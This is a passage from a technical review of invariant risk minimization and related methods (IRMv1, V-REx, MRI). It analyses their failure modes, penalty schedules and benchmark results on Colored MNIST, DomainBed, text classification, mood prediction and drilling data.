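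More environments of the same kind would not help. When 1.6ab = b, the value of c doesn't matter, so the predictor has zero IRMv1 penalty however reliable the colour is. At large λ, IRMv1 selects this predictor over 0.8 × shape if the colour is wrong less than about 29% of the time on average across the training environments. If that average is above about 71%, IRMv1 instead selects the counterpart with b = −0.331.

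However, all the predictors in the table except zero predict the same labels and differ only in confidence. They follow the shape when shape and colour disagree, so each is right 90% of the time at test. The extra solutions exist only when the label disagrees with the shape less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). For cross-entropy the limit is about 7.7%. The standard Colored MNIST avoids the problem because it has 25% label noise, so good results there do not show how IRMv1 would behave on cleaner labels.

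Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on the images, using 100 random choices of settings. On the standard task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the error rates in the table, the two were about equal, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately and in tasks where colour was the invariant feature, which are both closer to the two-input model.

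### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

IRM can choose a poor predictor even when it enforces the full constraint and every predictor that satisfies the constraint is truly invariant. In the earlier example with features U and V, IRM selects 0.3V over 0.3U if V happens to be informative in training, but in the worst case 0.3V does no better than always predicting zero. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors in this example, so the problem is not a lack of environments.

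Equal risk is a better criterion here. Among linear predictors, V-REx at large λ selects either 0.3U or 0.3U + 0.6V, each with a loss of 0.47 in every environment. IRMv1's weaker condition also helps. It permits 0.3U + 0.3V, which the full IRM constraint excludes because the average label given both features changes between environments. This predictor's loss never exceeds 0.47 and is lower wherever V is informative. Replacing IRM's constraint with IRMv1's weaker one can therefore help or hurt.

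### When two environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than spurious dimensions "seems unachievable in practice". But two environments were enough in the two-feature example and in the standard version of Colored MNIST, and three were enough in the linear simulations with ten effects.

The first two cases do not contradict the bound, because each has two environments and only one spurious feature (X2 or colour). The bound covers the worst case, in which each environment's spurious means can point in a new direction. In the simulations, the environments differed only in a few noise levels, not in a separate way for each of the ten effects.

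The same reasoning applies in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Suppose every environment's spurious mean is a multiple of one fixed vector, for example because only the greenness of the background varies. All directions at right angles to that vector are then pure noise, and with equal variances, two environments with different multiples are enough to exclude the spurious signal. The number of environments needed therefore depends on how many independent ways the spurious relations can change rather than on the number of spurious features. For medical images, even this smaller number could be large, because hospitals may differ in scanners, staining and patients all at once.

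Kamath and colleagues show more generally that almost any two environments determine all the predictors that satisfy the full IRM constraint, provided that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and that their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment (a strong form of smoothness). For the scalar constraint behind IRMv1, their proof needs infinitely many environments.

The problem with S1 and S2 remains despite their result. If we divided those features into a fine grid, there might be no combination that is exactly invariant in two typical environments, but some would come extremely close. With a finite λ, the difference would be too small to matter.

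Analytic dependence is also a restrictive assumption. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments in which only the reliability of the colour changes up to a certain point, and only the reliability of the shape changes after it. Training on all of the infinitely many environments before that point gives no information about how the later ones change. Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open whether stronger assumptions could reduce the number of environments required in their model to the order of the square root, or even the logarithm, of the number of spurious dimensions.

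### How different the environments must be

Any difference between environments in the right direction is enough for the exact constraints, but the size of the difference matters for a penalty with finite λ. In the two-feature model, suppose only σ2² changes between two environments, by Δ. On the line a + b = 1, the variance of the risks is then b⁴Δ²/4. If σ2² goes from 1 to 1.2 instead of from 1 to 3, Δ is a tenth as large, so V-REx needs a λ about 100 times as large to push the weight on X2 equally low.

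Zheng and Teng (2026) argue more broadly in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that larger differences between training environments improve any method, including ERM, and that this explains why ERM often matches methods designed for new environments.

Their main theorem does not support this. It assumes that the difference between any two of the m training environments, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most D. It then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any estimate is far from the true labelling rule in at most a share

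1 − (D + ln 2)/ln(m − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

of the environments, for D up to ln((m − 1)/2). The bound improves as D grows, but D is only an upper limit, so identical environments satisfy the assumption too. Take 1,000 identical environments and the largest permitted D, about 6.2. With δ = 0.05, the theorem says that any estimate is far from the truth in at most 4% of them. A classifier that is wrong on every input is far from the truth in all of them. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its main term has the form of Fano's inequality, a standard lower bound on error, and the proof may have turned that into an upper bound.

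Their experiments are more informative, though they confound the size of the shift with the noise in X2. In one, the data come from a model much like the two-feature model, with σY² = 1. One dataset has three environments, with σ1² and σ2² running from 1 to 3, and the other has thirty, with both running from 1 to 30. ERM came much closer to the causal predictor on the second dataset, which Zheng and Teng attribute to the larger shift. But ERM improved because the effect, X2, became noisier rather than because the environments differed more. Pooled training gives X2 a weight of 1/(1 + average σ2²), which is 0.33 for the first dataset and 0.06 for the second. A single environment with σ2² = 15.5 would also give 0.06, with no shift at all.

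They also trained on Colored MNIST with two pairs of environments. The table shows percentage accuracy in the usual test environment, where 90% of the colours are reversed.

| Method | Colours reversed in 10% and 20% | Colours reversed in 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| V-REx | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| IRM | 15.2 | 57.4 |

ERM improves for the same reason as before. In the second pair, colour is right 70% of the time on average, less than the 75% that shape allows, so relying on colour helps less in pooled training. IRM gains 42 points, twice as many as ERM, and goes from trailing ERM by 13 points to leading it by 8. This fits the idea that a penalty works better when there is a larger difference to detect. However, V-REx shows no such benefit, and with one set of results per method, the pattern may depend on the settings.

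More environments might also reduce the amount of data needed from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for ERM of the form A/m + B examples from each of m environments, where A and B depend on the desired accuracy and the model's complexity. The requirement falls as m grows but never goes below B.

The derivation has a gap because it assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss at least as low as that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. But the separate classifiers' average loss can never be higher. If two environments contain the same inputs with opposite labels, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples there are. The formula can therefore hold only if the environments more or less agree on the best classifier. In the cases that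 motivate IRM, they disagree whenever the classifier can use spurious features.

### Does "sufficient diversity" recover the causes?

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) covers several of these questions with a single phrase, "sufficient environment diversity". The paper states that, under this condition, any solution of IRM recovers a representation that retains all the information in the causal features. It explains in parentheses that the environments must "span the do-distribution", meaning the distributions that interventions produce. The proof consists of citations to Arjovsky and colleagues and to Peters and colleagues.

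The statement is false if diversity means many different environments. In the two-feature model, a thousand environments that differ only in σ1² would still lead IRM to the mixture of X1 and X2 described earlier, from which one cannot recover X1.

"Span" could also have its meaning from linear algebra, so that the distribution in every possible environment is a weighted sum of the training distributions, with negative weights allowed. Part of the claim then has a short proof. If w(h) is the prediction when the representation equals h, the IRM constraint under squared error says that

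E_e[(Y − w(h)) · 1(φ(X) = h)] = 0

in every training environment, where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is linear in the distribution, so it is also zero in every weighted sum. (For continuous representations, a range of values replaces the single value h.) A predictor that satisfies the constraint in training therefore satisfies it everywhere.

This gives invariance across the environments considered but does not identify causes. Even if the thousand environments that differ only in σ1² span every environment in which only σ1² changes, IRM would still select the mixture. IRM can exclude the mixture only if the set of possible environments includes changes to X2 and the training environments span those changes too.

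The condition is also very demanding. Fokoué illustrates the result with a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from hospitals that differ in image resolution and patient age. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, two hospitals would be enough only if there were a single spurious dimension. With nonlinear representations, they show that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to satisfying the constraint in training and still behave like ERM in a new hospital.

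The IRMv1 penalty, which Fokoué recommends for practice, can fail even when the training environments span all the possibilities. In the example where the colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time, the two training environments span every environment obtained by changing how reliable the colour is. The full IRM constraint then gives the correct predictor, but IRMv1 at large λ gives one that relies on colour even more than ERM does.

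## Finite data, flexible networks and optimisation

Most of the failures described so far would occur even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With a finite training set, a flexible network can also drive both penalties to zero by memorising the training labels, whichever features it uses.

### Penalties that vanish

For any λ, a network that memorises the training labels with enough confidence has a lower training objective than the invariant predictor, under both IRMv1 and V-REx. If a network gives every training label a probability of 99.999%, its cross-entropy is 0.00001 in every environment, so the V-REx penalty is zero. Rescaling the predictions would barely lower the risk, so the derivative that IRMv1 squares is only about 0.0001. Even at λ = 10,000, the IRMv1 penalty adds only about 0.0001 per environment to the objective. A classifier on Colored MNIST that uses only shape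 and memorises nothing has a risk of 0.56.

Such a network could follow the shape and memorise the 25% of labels that disagree with shape, or follow the colour and memorise the 15% that disagree with colour. The penalties are close to zero in both cases. But memorised exceptions don't help with new images, so the network that follows colour would be right on only 10% of test images.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* measured this effect by training a network on Colored MNIST with ordinary ERM and tracking both penalties without including either in the objective. Networks trained this way soon reach about 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test, which means they rely on colour. Yet both penalties shrank towards zero as the network came to fit the training data almost perfectly.

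### When to apply the penalty

A penalty therefore has to take effect before the network memorises its data. But if it takes effect too early, the network has no useful features yet, and the easiest way to lower the penalty is to predict the same thing for every image. On Colored MNIST, the best results came from raising λ sharply after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes raising λ when accuracy on held-out data from the training environments starts to fall behind accuracy on the training data, a rule that needs no test data. On this task the gap is a clear sign of memorisation, because no rule based on colour and shape is right more than 85% of the time on average. Waiting also gives the network time to learn shapes, since its accuracy on grey digits kept improving after it had learned to use colour. But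 the paper derives the rule from this one task and does not test it on another.

The two-feature model shows that an early penalty can do harm even without memorisation. In the example where σ1² and σY² are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, gradient descent at λ = 1,000 can get from the zero predictor to near the causal predictor without the IRMv1 objective ever rising. At λ = 10,000, the objective has a separate local minimum at about 0.15X1 − 0.07X2, where its value is just under 60. Every path from there to the causal predictor passes through values of about 66 or more, so gradient descent gets stuck. If training starts from ERM's predictor instead, gradient descent with the same penalty reaches about 0.98X1 + 0.11X2. Networks usually begin with predictions near zero, so a strong penalty from the start can trap them there.

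### How much data IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. The analysis considers a finite number N of candidate predictors. IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk among those whose estimated IRMv1 penalty is at most ε. Let ν be the excess risk one is willing to accept and δ the accepted probability of failure. L is a bound on the loss, and L′ is a bound on its derivative when the predictions are rescaled. The following numbers of examples are then enough:

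- ERM: (8L²/ν²) ln(2N/δ)
- IRM under covariate shift: the larger of (8L²/ν²) ln(4N/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2/δ)
- IRM with spurious features: (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

Under covariate shift, IRM and ERM approach the same predictor, which has the lowest risk. IRM's second term does not contain N in this case, because IRM only has to avoid rejecting that one predictor. With many candidates, IRM's first term is usually larger than its second and almost the same as ERM's first term. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, it is 4% larger than ERM's.

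When there are spurious features, ERM still needs no more examples than before, but it approaches a predictor that relies on those features. IRM has to estimate the penalty of every candidate accurately enough to reject the bad ones, so N now appears next to ε. The remaining predictors lie within a distance of the correct one that is proportional to √ε. Halving that distance means dividing ε by four, which requires 16 times as many examples.

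Like the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, this result requires many different environments, and the analysis uses twice as many environments as inputs. If Y is a polynomial of degree p in its causes, the number of environments grows like the number of inputs to the power p. The proof also assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment, which the IRM constraint itself does not require.

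The guarantee can be too optimistic when these assumptions fail. In the two-feature example with variances 10 and 20, the penalty can shrink as fast as b⁴, where b is the weight on X2. At that rate, halving b requires dividing ε by 16, which takes 256 times as many examples under the same bound.

The paper also reports experiments on Colored MNIST and on a version of it with covariate shift. In that version the labels have no noise, and the link between colour and label comes from keeping more of the images in which the two match. The table shows percent test error, averaged over ten runs.

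| Training images | Original: ERM | Original: IRM | Covariate shift: ERM | Covariate shift: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

On the original task, IRM did no better than ERM with 5,000 images, and with 60,000 its error was still well above the 25% of a perfect shape classifier. More data helped ERM little on this task, but it largely solved the problem for both methods under covariate shift. In a third version, where colour partly indicates whether the label was flipped, IRM's error with 60,000 images was 45%, better than ERM's 68% but close to guessing.

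Linear regressions with ten inputs gave a different pattern. When some inputs were effects of Y, the error in IRM's coefficients was about half that in ERM's with 50 examples (0.82 against 1.57) and about 70% of it with 2,000. IRM's lead with 50 examples may be partly because the experimenters used gradient descent for IRM and exact least squares for ERM. Under covariate shift with 2,000 examples, IRM's error was twice ERM's.

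### Collapse towards the zero predictor

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) report that IRMv1 with a fixed penalty weight often ended up at the zero predictor, even when they applied the penalty only late in training. They tried two remedies.

One alternative is to use a different optimiser, the augmented Lagrangian method. It adds a second term for each environment, a multiplier times the derivative that IRMv1 squares. The multiplier grows for as long as the derivative stays away from zero, which gradually enforces the constraint. The penalty weight can therefore stay at around 10 instead of 10,000, which avoids the kind of trap described above. However, in the example with variances 10 and 20, the two ellipses only touch at the causal predictor, so no finite multipliers would hold the solution there.

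The other remedy was a different constraint, which they call MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". IRM requires the average label given the prediction to be the same in every environment. MRI requires the same of the average prediction given the label, E[f(X) | Y]. In practice, Huh and Baidya require only that

E_e[f(X)Y] be the same in every environment e.

IRMv1 requires E_e[f(X)Y] to equal E_e[f(X)²], but both sides can differ between environments, so the equality doesn't ensure that anything stays constant. The MRI condition is linear in the coefficients of a linear predictor, so the predictors that satisfy it form a line or plane through zero instead of separate points. Training can therefore move from the zero predictor to a better one without violating the condition.

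The table gives test risk, with accuracy in brackets. In the pattern task, the orientation of the coarse stripes is the invariant feature and the orientation of the fine stripes is the spurious one. The version of Colored MNIST with cleaner labels has 10% label noise instead of 25%. The oracle is ERM trained on data from which Huh and Baidya removed the spurious correlation.

| Method | Patterns | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, cleaner labels |
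|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.16 (50%) | 1.44 (10%) | 0.73 (80%) |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 0.69 (52%) | 0.69 (23%) | 0.69 (52%) |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.51 (77%) | 0.69 (66%) | 0.47 (91%) |
| MRI, fixed penalty | 0.46 (85%) | 0.66 (63%) | 0.40 (86%) |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 (86%) | 0.64 (65%) | 0.29 (90%) |
| Oracle | 0.47 (86%) | 0.58 (74%) | 0.24 (94%) |

IRMv1 with a fixed penalty had a risk of 0.69 on all three tasks, the same as always giving both labels a probability of ½. On the standard Colored MNIST, its outputs were tiny but still tended to follow colour, with 73% accuracy in training and 23% at test. The augmented Lagrangian method made IRMv1 about as accurate as MRI on both versions of Colored MNIST. But on the version with cleaner labels, IRMv1 had a risk of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI, so its probabilities were much less reliable.

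### What MRI assumes

Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. They also assume that the invariant features and the label each have the same distribution in every environment. Their synthetic tasks satisfy this assumption by construction.

In the two-feature model, the practical MRI condition says that

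aσ1² + b(σ1² + σY²) is the same in every environment.

The variance σ2² does not appear, so changing it does not affect MRI. The table shows the predictor with the lowest average risk among those that satisfy the condition. In the last row, X2 = cY + N2, where c differs between environments.

| What changes | MRI selects |
|---|---|
| σ2² | ERM's predictor |
| σY² | Causal |
| σ1² | b(X2 − X1), with b = σY²/(σY² + σ2²) |
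| σ1² and σY², both from 10 to 20 | Zero predictor |
| The strength c of the link from Y to X2 | Causal |

MRI therefore works if the average effect of Y on X2 changes, as it does when colour becomes a less reliable sign of the label. If only the noise in X2 changes, MRI is no better than ERM, although IRM and V-REx both find the causal predictor. If σ1² changes, MRI discards most of the information X1 carries about Y. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, MRI does not get stuck near zero during optimisation, but its exact solution is the zero predictor.

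Huh and Baidya also tested MRI on two sets of photographs, where it was slightly less accurate than ERM. On one of them its test risk was lower (0.64 against 0.92), which suggests that it was less overconfident. They point out that neither MRI nor IRM can guarantee much if the environments barely overlap, as in these photographs.

### Resistance to wrong labels

Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that IRM and V-REx succeed on synthetic tasks partly because they keep the network from memorising wrong labels.

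One analysis uses a linear classifier with many more inputs than training examples. A few inputs are invariant or spurious features, and thousands are random noise that the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Many classifiers then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights.

Let n be the number of examples and η the share of labels flipped at random. Let γ be the share of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the true label. A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorise nη examples, and one based on the spurious feature has to memorise n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η). The invariant classifier therefore memorises

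n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

fewer examples. Each memorised example adds roughly the same amount, C, to the squared length of the weight vector. But the invariant features may themselves need larger weights than the spurious one, for example because shape is harder to learn than colour. According to their theorem, if this difference in squared length is at least n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C, the spurious classifier has the smaller weights overall, so gradient descent favours it over the invariant one.

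With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the invariant classifier has to memorise ten fewer examples than the spurious one if every label is correct, but only five fewer if 25% are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the advantage of using the invariant features, and more data increases it. In Qiao and Low's simulation of this case, with 3,000 noise inputs, increasing label noise led ERM to make far more errors on examples that contradict the spurious feature, and adding data reduced these errors.

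To explain why IRMv1 resists memorisation, Qiao and Low calculate its gradient treating a single example as a whole environment, and get the ERM gradient times a factor that can be negative. At λ = 100, the factor is negative when the network gives the example's label a probability between just over 50% and about 78%, so gradient descent makes the network less confident. Above 78%, the penalty speeds up memorisation instead. The penalty can therefore hold back an uncertain network but not one that has already begun to memorise, which is consistent with the importance of timing. For V-REx, they suggest that memorising lowers one environment's risk below the average, which makes that environment's weight negative. This can happen only if the risks fall at different speeds, because V-REx penalises only differences between them.

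The account was tested on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. The table shows test accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of flipped training labels that the network reproduced.

| Label noise | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| 5% | 89.2 (27) | 89.5 (17) | 90.9 (8) |
| 10% | 77.8 (32) | 86.5 (17) | 84.1 (17) |
| 15% | 63.1 (54) | 76.6 (32) | 82.3 (18) |
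| 25% | 39.5 (75) | 73.2 (27) | 57.8 (41) |

Without label noise, the penalties had no benefit. With more noise, ERM reproduced more of the wrong labels and lost accuracy faster than the other two methods. This fits the account, but the figures in brackets do not measure memorisation alone. In Colored MNIST, colour depends on the label after any flip, so a network that uses only colour reproduces about 85% of the flipped labels without memorising any of them.

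The row with 25% noise is also weak evidence. At that noise level, colour is the more accurate cue in training, so ERM would rely on it even with unlimited data. With 10% noise, shape is right 90% of the time, so ERM with unlimited data would rely on shape and score 90% at test. ERM's measured score of 77.8% therefore falls short because of finite data and training, and IRM and V-REx close at least half of that gap. Group DRO is not designed to find invariant features, but it scored 84.5% in the 10% row, about the same as V-REx. This supports the view that part of the gain does not come from invariance.

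Qiao and Low selected all these models with validation data from the test environment. On real images with added label noise, IRM and V-REx had no consistent advantage over ERM. One possible reason is that networks pre-trained on other images need little further training, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. On a bird dataset with 10% label noise, ERM reproduced 28% of the wrong labels, IRM 27% and V-REx 25%, so there was little memorisation for the penalties to prevent.

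### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

More recently, Lai and Wang related IRMv1 to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain, and proposed a different form of the penalty. Let D_e be the derivative that IRMv1 squares in environment e. The usual penalty is, up to a constant, the average of D_e² over the environments. Lai and Wang instead use the square of the average of |D_e|.

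The two penalties differ most when a single environment violates the condition. If D_e is 1 in one environment out of ten and 0 in the others, the usual penalty is 0.1 and the alternative is 0.01. The smaller penalty helps if the unusual environment has faulty labels, but it does harm if only that environment's data show that a feature is spurious. Both penalties are zero for the same predictors, including the zero predictor and any network that has memorised its data. In the example with variances 10 and 20, as λ grows, the weight on X2 shrinks equally slowly under both penalties.

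Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, adjust the penalty weight λ during training. A second network calculates λ from the predictor's parameters and learns to maximise the penalty, while the predictor learns to minimise the risk and the penalty together. For data without environment labels, another version also searches for the division into environments that maximises the penalty. They report that the learned weight outperformed a fixed one in most of their experiments.

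The benefit probably comes from the schedule for λ. The penalty is never negative, so the second network can always increase the weighted penalty by raising λ. With perfect optimisation, λ would go straight to its upper limit, which is the same as choosing a large λ from the start. In practice λ rises gradually, which gives the predictor time to learn useful features first, but the method does not tie this rise to signs of memorisation.

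Their theorems offer little reassurance. One is that any solution is an equilibrium in which the predictor does as well as possible against the strongest penalty, which almost restates the objective. The other is that training converges if step k has length 1/k^p for some p above 1. The steps then have a finite total length, so the parameters must settle somewhere, whether or not they have reached a solution. With p = 2, for example, the predictor's parameters can never move more than about 1.64 from where they started.

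## The record on benchmarks and in applications

### Colored MNIST and simulated robots

The best-known success of IRM and V-REx is on Colored MNIST. The table gives the accuracies that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports for the usual test environment.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% |
| IRM | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.0% |

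A perfect shape classifier would score 75%. The greyscale model has no access to colour, so its 73.0% is roughly the accuracy such a network can reach from shape alone. Both penalties come within about six points of that. The 1.8-point gap between them is too small to rank one above the other.

These results depend heavily on the settings, which were chosen by searches that used accuracy in the test environment. For the same task, Zheng and Teng report 15% for IRM, and Qiao and Low report 73%. V-REx ranges from 28% to 69% across papers.

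V-REx's lead on the simulated-robot tasks described earlier comes from a fairer test, because the experimenters chose the settings on a separate task, although they constructed those environments too.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, tested such methods under common rules in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their software suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, and the other five are collections of photographs and drawings, including camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues. Each environment serves in turn as the test environment while the method trains on the others. They tried every method with the same number of random combinations of settings.

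The suite has three rules for choosing among those combinations. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second holds out a whole training environment for validation. The third uses data from the test environment, which someone deploying a model in a new place would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

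No method reliably beat ERM, and none exceeded its average accuracy by more than about a point. On Colored MNIST, with validation data from the training environments, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%.

That looks like guessing, but it is an average over three test environments, two of which are easy. Suppose the test environment is the one with 10% of colours reversed. The training environments then reverse 20% and 90%, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% of the pooled data, and even ERM learns shape. The same happens when the environment with 20% reversed is the test, because colour then agrees with the label half the time in training. Colour is a tempting cue only when the test environment is the one with 90% reversed, and there a network that follows colour is right 10% of the time. A network that always uses the better training cue would therefore average

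(75% + 75% + 10%)/3 ≈ 53%.

IRM and V-REx can produce networks that use shape in the hard case, but the selection rule then discards them. On held-out training data, a network that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that follows shape at most 75%, so the rule selects the network that follows colour. Leaving out a training environment for selection does not help, because colour predicts the label 80% or 90% of the time there too. It also leaves only one environment for training, so the penalties have no other environment to compare it with. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with data from the test environment, accuracy rose to between 67% and 68% for IRM and V-REx, and to 58% for ERM.

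On the photographs and drawings, neither penalty consistently beat ERM, even with validation data from the test environment. Wong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with fixed, pre-computed image features. Average accuracy was 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM.

The environments in these five datasets are natural, in that nobody planted a shortcut in them, but their noise levels probably differ. DomainNet, the largest, mixes photographs and paintings with doodles that people drew in seconds, some of which are hard for anyone to recognise. In the original comparison, both penalties fell furthest behind ERM on this dataset, with about 34% accuracy against 41%. The gap is consistent with uneven noise, but doodles also look so different from photographs that the penalties may just have made training harder.

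### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report much better results for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, which compares it with ERM on text classification. They used DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

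They created a misleading cue in three ways:

- In the label-generated version, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- In the confounding version, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the cue. The cue misrepresented that variable in 1% of cases in one environment and 10% in the other.
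- In the selection version, they kept mostly examples in which some existing property, such as the length of a plot description, agreed with the label. The shares were again 70% and 90%.

At test, they reversed each cue completely. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ERM and then IRM.

| Source of the cue | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
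| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM gained between 7 and 58 points on data unlike the training data. On data like the training data it lost between 2 and 12 points, as expected, because it ignores a cue that is useful there. It did better when the cue's reliability differed more between the two environments, though even a small difference helped.

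This is a favourable setting for IRM. In the label-generated version, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels before dividing the data into environments, so the added noise was spread evenly across them. When they varied the flip rate from 0% to 25%, they used the same rate in both environments. They also kept the hidden variable's influence on the label fixed, and explain that IRM fails if this influence varies.

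The value λ = 100 was chosen by comparing accuracies in the test environment, and results could be sensitive to this choice. On news articles with selection bias and 20% label noise, raising λ from 100 to 125 cut accuracy from 80% to 61%.

The confounding results deserve less weight than the others. ERM outperforms every version of IRM in all the confounding tests in the paper's table of results for different values of λ, but the text says that IRM always wins. The paper also reports 48 combinations of dataset, cue, noise level and cue strength, but the numbers it lists multiply to 72. Leaving out one of the three kinds of cue would give 48.

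The experiment also bears on Qiao and Low's claim that the penalties succeed partly because they keep networks from memorising wrong labels. Its classifier for a two-class task has fewer than 800 weights and at least 70,000 training examples, so it can memorise very little. With no label noise and a cue generated from the label, IRM scored 68% on book reviews, compared with 41% for ERM, and 73% on news articles, compared with 81% for ERM. The gain on book reviews must therefore have another cause, most obviously the removal of an unstable cue.

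Two further tests used more meaningful cues. For one, Grunenwald and colleagues used biographies, in which gender is naturally associated with profession. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% at test. They also added 25% label noise, so both the environments and the noise were artificial. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% under ERM to 79% under IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

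The other test used film reviews with actors' names inserted. Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. At λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. At λ = 10, overall test accuracy was about the same as ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%). A strong penalty can therefore make a model more stable but less accurate overall if misleading names are rare.

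Earlier work on text suggests that IRM's performance depends on how the environments are constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that Dranker, He and Belinkov reported in 2021 that IRM brought limited benefits on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) when the environments were genres of writing. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

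### People and oil wells as environments

Few recent tests use environments that arose naturally. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPhone*, tried to predict students' moods from phone and Fitbit data. The data come from three annual rounds with about 100 participants each, who reported their stress and other feelings several times a day. For IRM and V-REx, each participant was an environment.

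The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random "high" report above a random "low" one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each score averages the published results for valence (how pleasant the mood is), arousal, stress and disturbance. MLP is an ordinary neural network of the same kind that IRM and V-REx used, and XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

| Model | New people, same year | Another year, trained on one year | Another year, trained on two |
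|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.527 |
| XGBoost | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.546 |
| IRM | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| V-REx | 0.555 | 0.537 | 0.538 |

For new people in the same year, none of the nine methods designed for new environments differed significantly from the MLP. For a new year, all nine gained between 0.003 and 0.007 when Zhang and colleagues reran the models and compared them participant by participant. The table suggests larger gains for IRM and V-REx, of about 0.01 to 0.02. In the participant-by-participant comparison, IRM's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but V-REx's was not. The tree-based models were still at least as good.

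All these scores are close to guessing, so there was little signal for any method to preserve. Label noise is also likely to vary across participants, because some people answer more carefully than others and people use rating scales differently. Zhang and colleagues divided the ratings into high and low at a single median for all training participants, so someone who rarely gives extreme ratings will have a different probability of a "high" label than someone else in the same state of mind. With two classes, this breaks both the IRM and V-REx constraints.

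In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used oil and gas wells as environments. Their models use surface measurements to predict stick-slip, a vibration in which the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins too fast. They trained on six wells and tested on three others, none from the same field as a training well. The numbers in the table measure the mismatch between predicted and actual stick-slip severity over time, so lower is better.

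| Model | Test well 1 | Test well 2 | Test well 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| IRM | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial training | 0.122 | 0.075 | 0.097 |

Adversarial training penalises features that reveal which well the data came from. IRM's error averaged about 8% below the baseline's, and the adversarial model's about 11% below. Yahia and colleagues also report that their approach detected 60% of severe episodes and the baseline 20%. They did not test V-REx.

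IRM's gain may come from extra layers rather than from the penalty. The baseline has a single output layer after its recurrent layers, whereas the IRM and adversarial models have an additional network there. An IRM model with λ = 0 would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra layers. The comparison with the adversarial model may have put IRM at a disadvantage, because the experimenters tuned the main settings on the adversarial model and tried only five values of λ for IRM.

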